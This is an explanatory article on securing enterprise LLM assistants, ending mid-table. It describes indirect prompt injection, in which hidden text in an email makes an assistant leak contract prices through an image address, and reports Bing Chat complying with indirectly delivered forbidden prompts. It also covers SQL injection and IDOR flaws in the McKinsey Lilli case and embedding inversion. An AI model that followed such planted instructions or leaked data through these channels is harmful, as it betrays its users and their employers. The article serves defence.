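# Direct and indirect attacks on enterprise applications built on language models

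## How an enterprise LLM application works and the two ways to attack it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of one. On its own, it has no access to a company's records. Companies give it access by building an application that connects the model to their mail, documents and databases, so that employees can ask questions in plain language and get answers drawn from all of these sources. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a well-known example. This access also makes the application worth attacking. An attacker can reach the data in two ways: by breaking into the application or the data stores behind it, or by getting the model to output the data.

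As an example, a hypothetical firm has 2,000 employees and an assistant that reads staff email, a document store and an HR table. Employees can see their own row of the HR table, and only the HR team can see all of it. The assistant can create files, and its answers can contain links and images.

### From sign-in to log

Suppose a purchasing manager at the firm asks the assistant which delivery dates the packaging supplier has agreed to.

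She first has to sign in. An identity provider, the service that checks her password and second factor, confirms who she is, and the application attaches an authorisation token to her question. (This token is a digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model produces.) In the workflow of Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, a guide for developers, the application sends the question and the pass to an orchestrator, which is ordinary program code that manages everything between the user and the model. The pass has to accompany the request all the way to the last store, because a store cannot block the wrong person if it cannot identify the user.

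With every question, the orchestrator also sends the model the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The firm's system prompt is a paragraph of English telling the assistant to answer from company sources and not to reveal confidential material. It influences the model's answers but cannot enforce these rules.

Next the orchestrator searches the datastore, meaning the databases, files, search indexes and chat logs behind the application. It reaches systems such as the mail server through connectors, which are links that let the application read or change another system, usually authorised by a stored token. The orchestrator takes the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

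Permissions take effect during the search. In its guide, Microsoft tells developers to filter the results so that only data the user may see is passed on, and it says Copilot reaches only what the signed-in user can already open. For the purchasing manager, that means her own mailbox, the purchasing folders and one row of the HR table. The filter has to work at this stage because program code can still withhold a document. Once the text has gone into the model, only the model's own behaviour and any later checks can keep it off the screen.

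The orchestrator now joins the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved content into one text, called the context, and later adds any tool results. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) gives a typical layout, with the system prompt first, then the user's request, then the document excerpts, and last a marker after which the answer begins. In the purchasing manager's case, the excerpts are a contract and three emails. The supplier wrote one of the emails, so the context now includes text from an outsider a few lines below the developer's instructions.

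The model may answer at once or request a tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs a tool itself. It outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the application carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or finishes. If the manager wants the dates in a spreadsheet, the model requests a file, and the firm's code can either create it or refuse. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation. Several searches may take place before the application receives any response, so the firm's code has no chance to refuse them.

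The application usually processes the answer before the user sees it. According to Microsoft, this stage in Copilot includes safety and compliance checks, further calls to the company's data, and the generation of commands for the app. The manager's browser then displays the result, turning addresses into links and fetching any images from the servers named in their addresses. An image's address can also carry data, which the browser sends to the server when it requests the image. Security people use the term "outbound channel" for any route by which data handled by the model can reach an outsider, whether through a link, an image request or a created file.

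The application also keeps logs. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat, a sister product that by default draws on the public web rather than company files, logs both the prompt and the response before the user sees the response, and stores them for audit and legal discovery. These logs help investigators, but they also contain copies of any sensitive material people asked about, so they are part of the datastore that needs protecting.

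### Two attacks on the same firm

A direct attack takes data from the application, its datastore or its connected systems without relying on the model. Suppose the firm's assistant lets users preview the documents behind an answer, and the preview address contains the document's number. The code checks that the user has signed in, but not that he is allowed to open that particular document. A temporary warehouse worker can change the number to open a contract he is not authorised to see, then try other numbers to go through the rest of the document store. Checking the user's authorisation for each document closes the gap, as it would in any web application.

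An indirect attack gets the model to retrieve or reveal data by manipulating its inputs or by posing as a user. Suppose an outsider emails the purchasing manager a notice about delivery dates. The email also contains instructions to the assistant, written below the signature in white type on a white background. A week later, she asks her question about the packaging supplier. The search retrieves the notice because it is in her mailbox and is about delivery dates. The model follows the hidden instructions and adds an image to its answer, with the prices from the contract written into the image's address. When her browser requests the image, the outsider's server receives the address and records the prices in it.

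Sign-in worked in this second case, and so did the permission filter, because the manager was entitled to read every passage the search returned. One failure was that the display step let a request go to an unknown server, which the firm can prevent by showing images only from addresses it has approved. The other was that an outsider's text steered an assistant acting for an employee, and this problem has no comparably simple fix.

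The hidden instructions are a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The injection is indirect when the attacker places the text in content that the model reads, such as an email, document or web page, and direct when the person using the application types it. The email attack was zero-click, meaning that it needed nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the application. EchoLeak, an attack chain against Copilot on which Balashov and colleagues model one of their simulations, also began with an email.

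Some indirect attacks involve no injection. For example, an attacker who takes over an HR clerk's session can ask for the salary table, and the model will retrieve and summarise it because the request appears to come from the clerk.

### Instructions and data in one context

The email attack resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the SQL language to give commands to a database. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name, and careless code inserts whatever the visitor types into a command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it as part of the command. In both attacks, a program combines trusted instructions with untrusted text, and the system that receives the result executes something its owner meant as data.

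In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts that the two attacks are similar but argues that the comparison is misleading. SQL injection can be properly fixed with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the value so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command, whatever it contains. A model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the system prompt and the supplier's email. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

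Developers put role labels around the system prompt, the user's request and the tool output, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt the most authority and tool output the least. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels. They wrapped neutral passages of web text in each of five role labels, one at a time, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the differences that the labels caused.

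They then ran the probe in gpt-oss-20b, an open model, on a short conversation about gardening. The probe rated the passages of the model's own reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The rating depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the labels. The same thing happened across several models with text that reads like a user's request but is labelled as tool output, as a planted email would be.

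To test whether the probe's readings relate to behaviour, Ye and colleagues compared them with the outcomes of 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) leak data. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, rose from 2% where the probe found least role confusion to 70% where it found most. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment supports a causal link. Rewriting one kind of attack text in a different style, with its argument intact, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues ran the attacks on models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier. Newer models may well confuse roles less often, but that would still fall short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

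Labels and warnings are still useful engineering practices, but they do not amount to a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It cites the record of adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence they target.

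That is an unproven conjecture. The survey lists designs that might do better, including typed regions of the context and blocks of data that the model cannot treat as commands. But the comparison with SQL has a second flaw that better engineering would not remove. An assistant often needs to follow instructions in a document, whereas a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command. If an employee asks the firm's assistant to prepare an expenses claim according to the finance team's guide, the assistant has to follow the instructions in the guide, even though the guide is retrieved data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives similar cases, such as an agent that learns from a web page how to use a service. A model that ignored every instruction in its data would be safer but much less useful, and false information could still mislead it. For example, a wrong bank account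 number in an email can end up in a payment even if the email contains no instructions.

### The confused deputy

A program in the assistant's position has long been called a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

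Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and whoever was running it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Tymshare first let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he called capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output.

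The firm's assistant is a deputy of this kind. It works with the purchasing manager's permissions, and the planted email gets it to use them on the sender's behalf. The permission filter works well against a nosy colleague, but it did not stop this attack because it only checks whose session is open, and the session was the manager's.

Hardy's remedy only partly applies to language models. Tymshare's programmers could change the compiler so that it stated which authority lay behind each request to open a file. A model has no place where a programmer could make that change, because it chooses its action from the whole context at once. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, and to consider dropping the LLM where the remaining risk is too high. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon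 Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the firm's assistant from opening the firm's own contract while the supplier's email was in the context.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on operating systems research. It treats the model as an untrusted component, like any program a user might run, and uses separate code, called a reference monitor, to check every action that involves a protected resource. The monitor permits or rejects each action according to an explicit policy, so even a confused model cannot take an action the policy forbids. Writing that policy is the hard part because an assistant's tasks change with every question.

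### Other meanings of "direct" and "indirect"

Writers use "direct" and "indirect" inconsistently, which makes security reports easy to misread. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In this paper, the attacker has no access to the application. He places instructions in material that somebody else's model is likely to retrieve, and the model receives them when it retrieves that material.

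They sort the attacks by delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the text on a web page or in a document for a search to find. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for example by email. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks a user into pasting it into the chat. The goals they consider include data theft, fraud, false summaries, denial of service, and instructions that spread by email from one assistant to the next. They tested many of these attacks on their own applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it complied when such prompts arrived indirectly. These were single demonstrations on models that are now old, so they show that the attack is possible but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds today.

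Balashov and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect attacks differently. They call an attack direct when a single request is openly suspicious, and they assume existing controls stop most of these. Their "multi-stage (indirect)" class includes planted content, a series of harmless-looking questions that together expose a secret, and requests for the secret in coded form. In the last two, the attacker is the person typing, which Greshake and colleagues' term excludes. Neither scheme covers the warehouse worker who never involved the model.

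| What the attacker does | Greshake and colleagues | Balashov and colleagues | Class of attack on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes files through an unprotected interface | Not covered | Not covered | Direct |
| Types one openly suspicious request | Prompt injection by the user | Direct | Indirect (direct prompt injection) |
| Draws out a secret over many harmless-looking questions | Not covered | Multi-stage (indirect) | Indirect |
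| Plants instructions in an email, document or web page | Indirect prompt injection | Multi-stage (indirect) | Indirect (indirect prompt injection) |

The second row looks like a contradiction because "direct" has two meanings here. In "direct prompt injection" it describes how the text reaches the model, whereas a direct attack doesn't use the model at all. User-driven delivery is harder to classify because the victim types in text that the attacker wrote. It is still an indirect attack, since the data comes out only if the model follows the attacker's instructions, but a log will contain only an employee's own request.

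## Mapping what the model reads and where its output goes

A model may follow an instruction in any part of its context, so anyone securing the firm's assistant has to find out what text can get into the context, who can write it, and where the output can go. Security engineers usually record this in a data-flow diagram. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), such a diagram consists of external entities, processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. At the firm, the packaging supplier is an external entity, the orchestrator is a process, the HR table is a data store, and a retrieved email on its way to the model is a data flow.

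### Drawing up the map

It is easiest to begin with lists and leave the drawing until last.

1. List every source that enters the context. Besides mail, documents and tables, this includes the system prompt, the user's request, tool results and anything the application remembers from earlier chats.
2. Note who can write to each source. Ownership is a poor guide, because the firm owns its mailboxes but anyone with an email address can put text in them.
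3. Note whose permissions govern retrieval. A connector may search as the signed-in user, or it may use a broad account of its own and return records that the user could never open.
4. List every tool and what it can read, change or send.
5. List every outbound channel and who could be at the other end.
6. Draw the trust boundaries, which are lines between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust.

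Step 2 requires the most judgement. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an email agent's reading tools by who controls the content, treating contacts and drafts as trusted and received mail and attachments as untrusted. This is a good start, but a draft reply usually quotes the message it answers, so it can contain an outsider's text. A company's document store needs the same care. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the store and the software that indexes it among the components whose compromise undermines the whole system. If suppliers can upload files that the firm then indexes, outsiders are writing into one of those components.

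OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that approving access to a familiar service is different from approving everything the service can do. One connector may allow both searching support tickets and sending them to an outside address. OpenAI also advises companies to review tools in combination, because a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages can look harmless separately.

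*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by GTKlondike, draws three boundaries around the model, separating it from outside sources of text, the functions it can call, and private data. The boundary with outside sources needs checks in both directions, because an outsider's text can steer the model and the model's output can then harm the user, for instance with a script that runs in the browser. At the boundary with private data, GTKlondike recommends ordinary access controls on the data source itself.

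A more detailed diagram can have more lines. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, uses eight. It treats every flow across a line as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a line are secure. That assumption saves a lot of work, but it makes where the lines are drawn critical. If the firm draws one line around its entire document store, the analysis will leave out the suppliers' uploads.

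Threat models differ in how far they trust the user and the model. *ToolMinimize* (2026) treats the step from user to agent as trusted. That suits its purpose of limiting how much of a user's information reaches outside tools, but it would be a mistake in a map of data theft, where the user may be the thief. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper for the security company NCC Group, recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker. *Agentao* (2026) describes it more mildly as an unreliable component that hostile text can manipulate. Either view places the model outside the trust boundary around the data.

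### The lethal trifecta

Most of the flows on a finished map are harmless. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick way to find the dangerous combinations. An attacker can steal data through planted text if the model has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The earlier example of the emailed delivery notice had all three: private contract prices, an outsider's text and an image request.

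Removing any one of these stops the theft. Without untrusted content, the attacker has nowhere to put instructions. Without private data, the model may follow the instructions but has nothing worth sending. Without an outbound channel, the model may even collect the prices, but only the purchasing manager sees them. This defence works even if the model doesn't detect the attack, which is why Willison prefers it to filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks.

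The removal has to be complete, however. If an application blocks images but allows clickable links, data can still leave through the links. Willison counts any web request as a possible channel, whether it calls another service, loads an image or follows a link the user clicks.

Vendors fixed most of the cases Willison lists by closing the outbound route. Willison (2026) still considers that route the easiest part to restrict without making the product much less useful. He welcomed Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests with fixed rules rather than another model's judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach the model in this mode and make its answers wrong.

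### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within a session. If it needs all three without starting a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, such as human approval.

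Property C is the main difference from the trifecta. Willison's test covers only data theft, while "change state" also includes an agent that deletes files or makes a payment on an outsider's instructions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email agent that receives a message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without sensitive data. The developer can also restrict C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An attacker can still get past the sender restriction by taking over a trusted supplier's mailbox.

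Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web with no access to internal systems, then gain that access once its ability to communicate is turned off. The switch has to be one-way because the web text remains in the context.

Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg of Meta explained that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only systems that aren't sensitive. This answers the objection but makes B harder to assess, because someone has to decide which systems are sensitive.

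A more serious objection is that useful assistants need all three properties. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts what companies can do with agents. Meta concedes that the rule poorly suits some uses people want, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

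People asked to approve an agent's actions can let dangerous ones through. Willison reports a study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 planted-text attacks succeeded against its newest models with the reviewer on. Meta intends its limit to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so results like this could eventually justify relaxing it. But the test covered coding agents in 72 scenarios, and Willison wants more independent confirmation.

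For the firm, the objection is weaker than it first appears. The assistant has to read outsiders' mail and private contracts and show its answers to employees, but it doesn't have to make employees' browsers contact unknown servers. An agent that answers customers' emails unattended is a harder case because it has to send text to outsiders.

### What these tests miss

The warehouse worker who changed the number in a preview address needed none of the three parts, because the model was not involved in his attack. An application can therefore pass both tests and still expose every document it holds. The tests also miss an attacker who takes over an HR clerk's session, since he needs neither planted text nor an outbound channel.

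Such attacks are a substantial part of the public record. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* collects 36 incidents and research cases. It files five under planted instructions in retrieved content, and eleven under supply-chain compromise, leaks through logs, and ordinary application flaws. Intrinsec chose the cases for their relevance, so the counts don't show how often each type of attack occurs. A map of what the model reads and where its output goes also helps against direct attacks, because it lists every store and interface that needs its own access check.

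### The firm's map

At the hypothetical firm, suppliers can upload documents to folders they share with the purchasing department. The assistant can save a new file in any folder its user can write to, including those shared folders.

| Source | Who can write to it | Whose permissions govern retrieval | Can hold an outsider's text | Holds private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The firm's developers | None, always included | No | It should not |
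| User's request | The user, who may paste in anyone's text | None, typed by the user | Yes | Sometimes |
| Mailbox | Anyone with an email address | The signed-in user's | Yes | Yes |
| Document store | Staff, and suppliers in shared folders | The signed-in user's | Yes | Yes |
| HR table | The HR team | The signed-in user's: one row, or all rows for the HR team | No | Yes |
| Result of creating a file | The firm's file service | The signed-in user's | No | No |

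An outsider's text can enter through three sources: a passage pasted into the user's request, a planted email in the mailbox, and a supplier's document in the document store. Data can leave through three channels: an image in the answer, a link in the answer, and a file saved in a shared folder. Each source can be paired with each channel, which makes nine paths. In general, the number of paths is the number of sources outsiders can write to multiplied by the number of outbound channels, provided that one session can combine any source with any channel.

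| Change to the application | Sources open to outsiders | Outbound channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Disconnect the mailbox | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Load images only from approved addresses | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Restrict images and links to approved addresses | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Restrict both, and save no files in shared folders | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Disconnecting the mailbox removes as many paths as restricting images, but it also removes much of the reason for having the assistant. The firm can remove every path by closing output channels, which lets employees keep every source.

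Some paths are more dangerous than others. An image loads automatically, a link needs a click, and a shared file helps only an attacker who can open the folder, so the firm should restrict images first. Disconnecting the HR table would leave the count at nine but reduce what an attacker could steal. The loss also depends on who is signed in. A planted email can expose one row of the table if the assistant reads it for the purchasing manager, but all 2,000 if the assistant reads it for an HR clerk.

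### How a map goes wrong

A map based on the product description tends to omit sources that nobody thinks of as documents. A mail connector may also return calendar invitations, which outsiders can send. Intrinsec describes GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which a planted invitation could take effect when an employee ran an ordinary search. Search results also often include file names, which the sender of an attachment can choose. Messages from other agents belong on the map too, since those agents may have read planted text.

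Chat memory is easy to overlook because it seems to belong to the user. Intrinsec cites Microsoft researchers who found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "summarise with AI" links. Clicking a link opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. Memory also weakens any limit that applies within a single session. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a private budget for one user and later includes it in an answer to another.

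Some output channels are also easy to overlook. Chat programs often request a linked page to build a preview, and some mail filters open links to check for malware. Either service can send data out through a link before anyone clicks it, and because the request comes from a server, restrictions in the employee's browser don't apply. Even a message to the user's own inbox can be a channel if opening it loads an outside image, as Willison reports of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. A list of approved addresses won't stop data from leaking if it includes a site where an attacker can collect uploads.

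Overlooking an output channel does more damage than overlooking a source. If the firm has closed all three channels on its map, an assistant that also reads calendars adds no new path, because the data still has no way out. But an overlooked link-preview service would open a path from each of the four sources that outsiders can write to, including calendars.

Updates can also make an accurate map wrong. OpenAI notes that a connector that only reads data today may be able to write or send it in its next version. It advises companies to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

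## Checking the application and its datastore

In a direct attack, some part of the application gives out data without properly checking who is asking for it. The firm's map lists the interfaces and stores where this could happen, so the next step is to test each one. Most of these checks are older than language models, but they matter more in an LLM application because a single database may hold the company's documents, everyone's chats and the instructions the model follows.

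### The McKinsey Lilli case

Lilli is an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023 for its more than 43,000 employees. Employees use it to chat, analyse files and search over 100,000 internal documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security start-up attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026 with an autonomous AI agent that was given no credentials.

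The agent first found the public documentation for Lilli's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the individual addresses that accept requests. Most required the caller to sign in, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to the database.

Requests to this endpoint used JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. In a search request, the field name might be "query" and the value "packaging contracts". Lilli's code handled the values safely, with a parameterised query. But it copied the field names directly into the SQL command, so a caller could put SQL in a field name and the database would run it. The database's error messages repeated the field names, which revealed the flaw and, over fifteen attempts, how the command was built.

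CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage. According to CodeWall, the exposed data included 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 95 model configurations with their system prompts, and 3.68 million document passages that Lilli searched to answer questions.

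CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. It says McKinsey closed all the open endpoints the next day, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the company fixed the problem within hours. It adds that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

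McKinsey's confirmation makes the flaw credible, but the scale is less certain. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and its post ends by inviting potential customers to get in touch. Kiledjian (2026) points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that the post includes no screenshots or other proof, and that the figures might be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. He distinguishes between data an attacker could reach, data someone accessed and data someone copied out. CodeWall's figures mostly describe what was reachable, while McKinsey's statement is about access, so both could be true. McKinsey's statement also covers only client data, whereas CodeWall describes reading employee identifiers and search histories.

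Price told The Stack that McKinsey's public disclosure policy amounted to permission for the test. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* and Kiledjian both call that debatable. A company that publishes such a policy should state which production systems it covers and how far a tester may go.

### Endpoints that need no sign-in

At most 11% of Lilli's documented endpoints were open, and the agent needed only one. Developers often protect endpoints individually, so a single omission leaves an endpoint open. It is safer for a gateway in front of the application to reject every request without a valid sign-in, except requests to a short list of public endpoints. An endpoint that developers forget about is then closed by default.

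Hiding the documentation is worthwhile but doesn't fix anything, since an attacker can discover many endpoints by watching the requests a browser makes.

To show that this check is in place, the firm needs a complete list of endpoints, generated from the running code because documentation goes out of date. A script can call each endpoint with no credentials, and again with an expired pass, and record the responses. Every endpoint not on the public list should reject both calls. The script should run after each release and include test environments, especially any that contain copies of real data.

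An application that rejects requests without credentials may still accept the wrong credentials. BodySnatcher, a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform, let outsiders pose as legitimate users.

### Database injection

Parameterised queries protected the values in Lilli's requests, but in SQL a parameter can't stand for the name of a table or column. If the code has to choose a column based on the request, it should look the name up in a fixed list and reject anything else. The application should show users only a generic error message and log the details.

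The application's database account should also have only the permissions it needs. An endpoint that saves search queries only needs to add rows to one table. With an account limited to that, the flaw in Lilli would have exposed far less, and the attacker could not have changed the system prompts.

Some assistants turn an employee's question into SQL. Query parameters can't help here, because the model writes the whole command. The database has to enforce the limits, through a read-only account that can access only the rows the signed-in user may see.

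A clean scan is weak evidence that an application is free of injection flaws. According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers missed this flaw for more than two years, and ZAP, a widely used scanner that CodeWall tried, also missed it. Kiledjian explains that most tools test the values in a request but not the field names. He recommends reviewing any code that uses field names to build queries.

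Better evidence would be a list of every place where the code assembles a query from text, with a reviewer's note on where each piece comes from. The list should include sort orders and filter names, which often also come from the request. An automated test can check that each endpoint rejects unexpected field names. The firm should also keep a printout of the database account's permissions, which shows how much an attacker could do with a flaw the reviewers missed.

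### Access to individual records

CodeWall says its agent combined the injection with a second flaw, an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), to read individual employees' search histories. The warehouse worker exploited the same kind of flaw when he changed the number in a preview address to open other documents.

The fix is for the server to check on every request whether this user may perform this action on this record. The server has to take the user's identity from the verified sign-in, not from a field in the request, which the user could edit. Long random identifiers are harder to guess, but they leak through shared links, browser histories and logs, so they can't replace the check.

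LLM applications tend to store more kinds of record than their developers remember to protect. The firm's assistant stores documents, chats, uploaded files, previews, search histories and generated spreadsheets. A tester can create one of each with one employee's account, then try to read, change and delete them from a colleague's account. All 18 requests should fail. The two accounts should have the same role, because a test that uses an ordinary user and an administrator can miss leaks between colleagues. A saved set of these tests that runs with every release is good evidence that the check is in place.

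### Writable prompts and retrieval content

CodeWall says that Lilli's system prompts were in a database that CodeWall's agent could write to, and that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, without releasing any new code. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts, and Kiledjian doubts that the post gives enough detail to substantiate full write access. But the risk exists wherever an application loads its prompts from a database that an attacker might change.

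An attacker who gains write access to the system prompt in a single break-in can control every later answer. The system prompt accompanies every question, and the model gives it more weight than any retrieved text. A planted email affects only the employees whose searches retrieve it, and the model may not follow its instructions. By editing the firm's system prompt, an attacker could make the assistant give a false bank account number whenever someone asks about a supplier's payment details. He could also make every answer leak data through an image, as the planted email did in one answer.

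On the firm's map, only developers can write to the system prompt. If an attacker can too, the sources open to outsiders rise from three to four and, with three outbound channels, the paths rise from nine to twelve. Closing the channels would not fix the false account number, but it would still stop the data from leaving, unless the list of approved image addresses is in the same database and the attacker can edit that as well.

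Retrieval content carries a similar risk. Someone who can write to the search index can alter a passage, and the assistant will present the altered version as company information to anyone who asks a related question. The source document may remain correct, so only an employee who opens it would notice the change. If the index also stores each passage's permissions, the attacker can change who is allowed to read it, and the permission filter will apply the new rule.

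Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends version histories, integrity checks, access controls and audit trails for both prompts and retrieval content. The simplest arrangement for prompts is to store them with the source code, so that someone reviews every change, and to deny the running application permission to edit them.

If staff have to edit prompts in a database, the application can compute a hash of each prompt on loading, which is a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes. The application compares this hash with an approved one stored elsewhere and rejects the prompt if they don't match. The approved hashes need their own access controls, because an attacker who can change both a prompt and its approved hash can make them match.

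The firm can check retrieval content by periodically rebuilding a sample of passages from the source documents and comparing their text and permissions with those in the index. This detects tampering with the index but not with the source documents, which need their own version history.

CodeWall claims that changing a prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because it depends on whether the company logs database changes and keeps old versions of its configuration. The company can test its safeguards by changing a prompt and a passage directly in a test copy of the database. They are working if the application rejects the prompt, the comparison flags the passage, the log identifies the account that made each change, and staff can restore the earlier versions.

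### Exposed databases and vector indexes

An attacker doesn't need an injection flaw if the database is open to the internet. In early 2026, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases belonging to Sears Home Services that had neither passwords nor encryption. According to Wharton, they contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI chatbots and voice agents, along with names, home addresses and phone numbers. Some recordings ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended. The company secured the databases after Fowler reported them. His discovery shows that the data was exposed, but not that a criminal took it.

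A database should have no public network address and should require a credential even from inside the company's network. Chat logs need a deletion date. Audit and legal rules may require the company to keep some of them, but it can delete recordings and transcripts that nobody has a reason to keep.

To verify this, someone outside the firm's network should scan every address the firm uses, including those in cloud accounts and test environments, and try to connect without a password. The inventory has to include stores that vendors run for the firm. To check deletion, the firm can find the oldest chat in each store, including the backups, and confirm that its date is within the retention limit.

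Vector indexes need the same checks, although companies may not think of them as databases of documents. An embedding model converts each passage of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index stores these embeddings. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the purchasing manager asks about delivery dates, the application converts her question too and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack that the company had processed all of its knowledge into stores of this kind.

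Many indexes store the original passage beside its embedding, so anyone who can open the index can read the text. Others store only the embeddings, sometimes because the company believes nobody can turn them back into words.

### Recovering text from embeddings

That belief is wrong for short texts. Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding, and the best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker has a stolen embedding *e* and can run the same embedding model, φ, on any text. The attacker tries to find the unknown text *x* for which φ(*x*) = *e*.

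1. A trained model makes a first guess, *x*₀, from *e*.
2. The attacker runs the embedding model on the guess to get φ(*x*₀).
3. A second trained model takes *e*, φ(*x*₀), the difference between them and the words of the guess, and produces a better guess, *x*₁.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with each new guess, until the embeddings stop getting closer or a set number of rounds is over.

In Morris and colleagues' strongest reported setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results using the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They also recovered some of the difficult passwords in a leaked collection, even though a password has little meaning for an embedding to represent. But the method was sensitive to text length, and they conclude that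 it works under ideal conditions.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested newer commercial models on 800 texts per category, using up to five rounds of correction. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short question. The table shows how often the reconstruction matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
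|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
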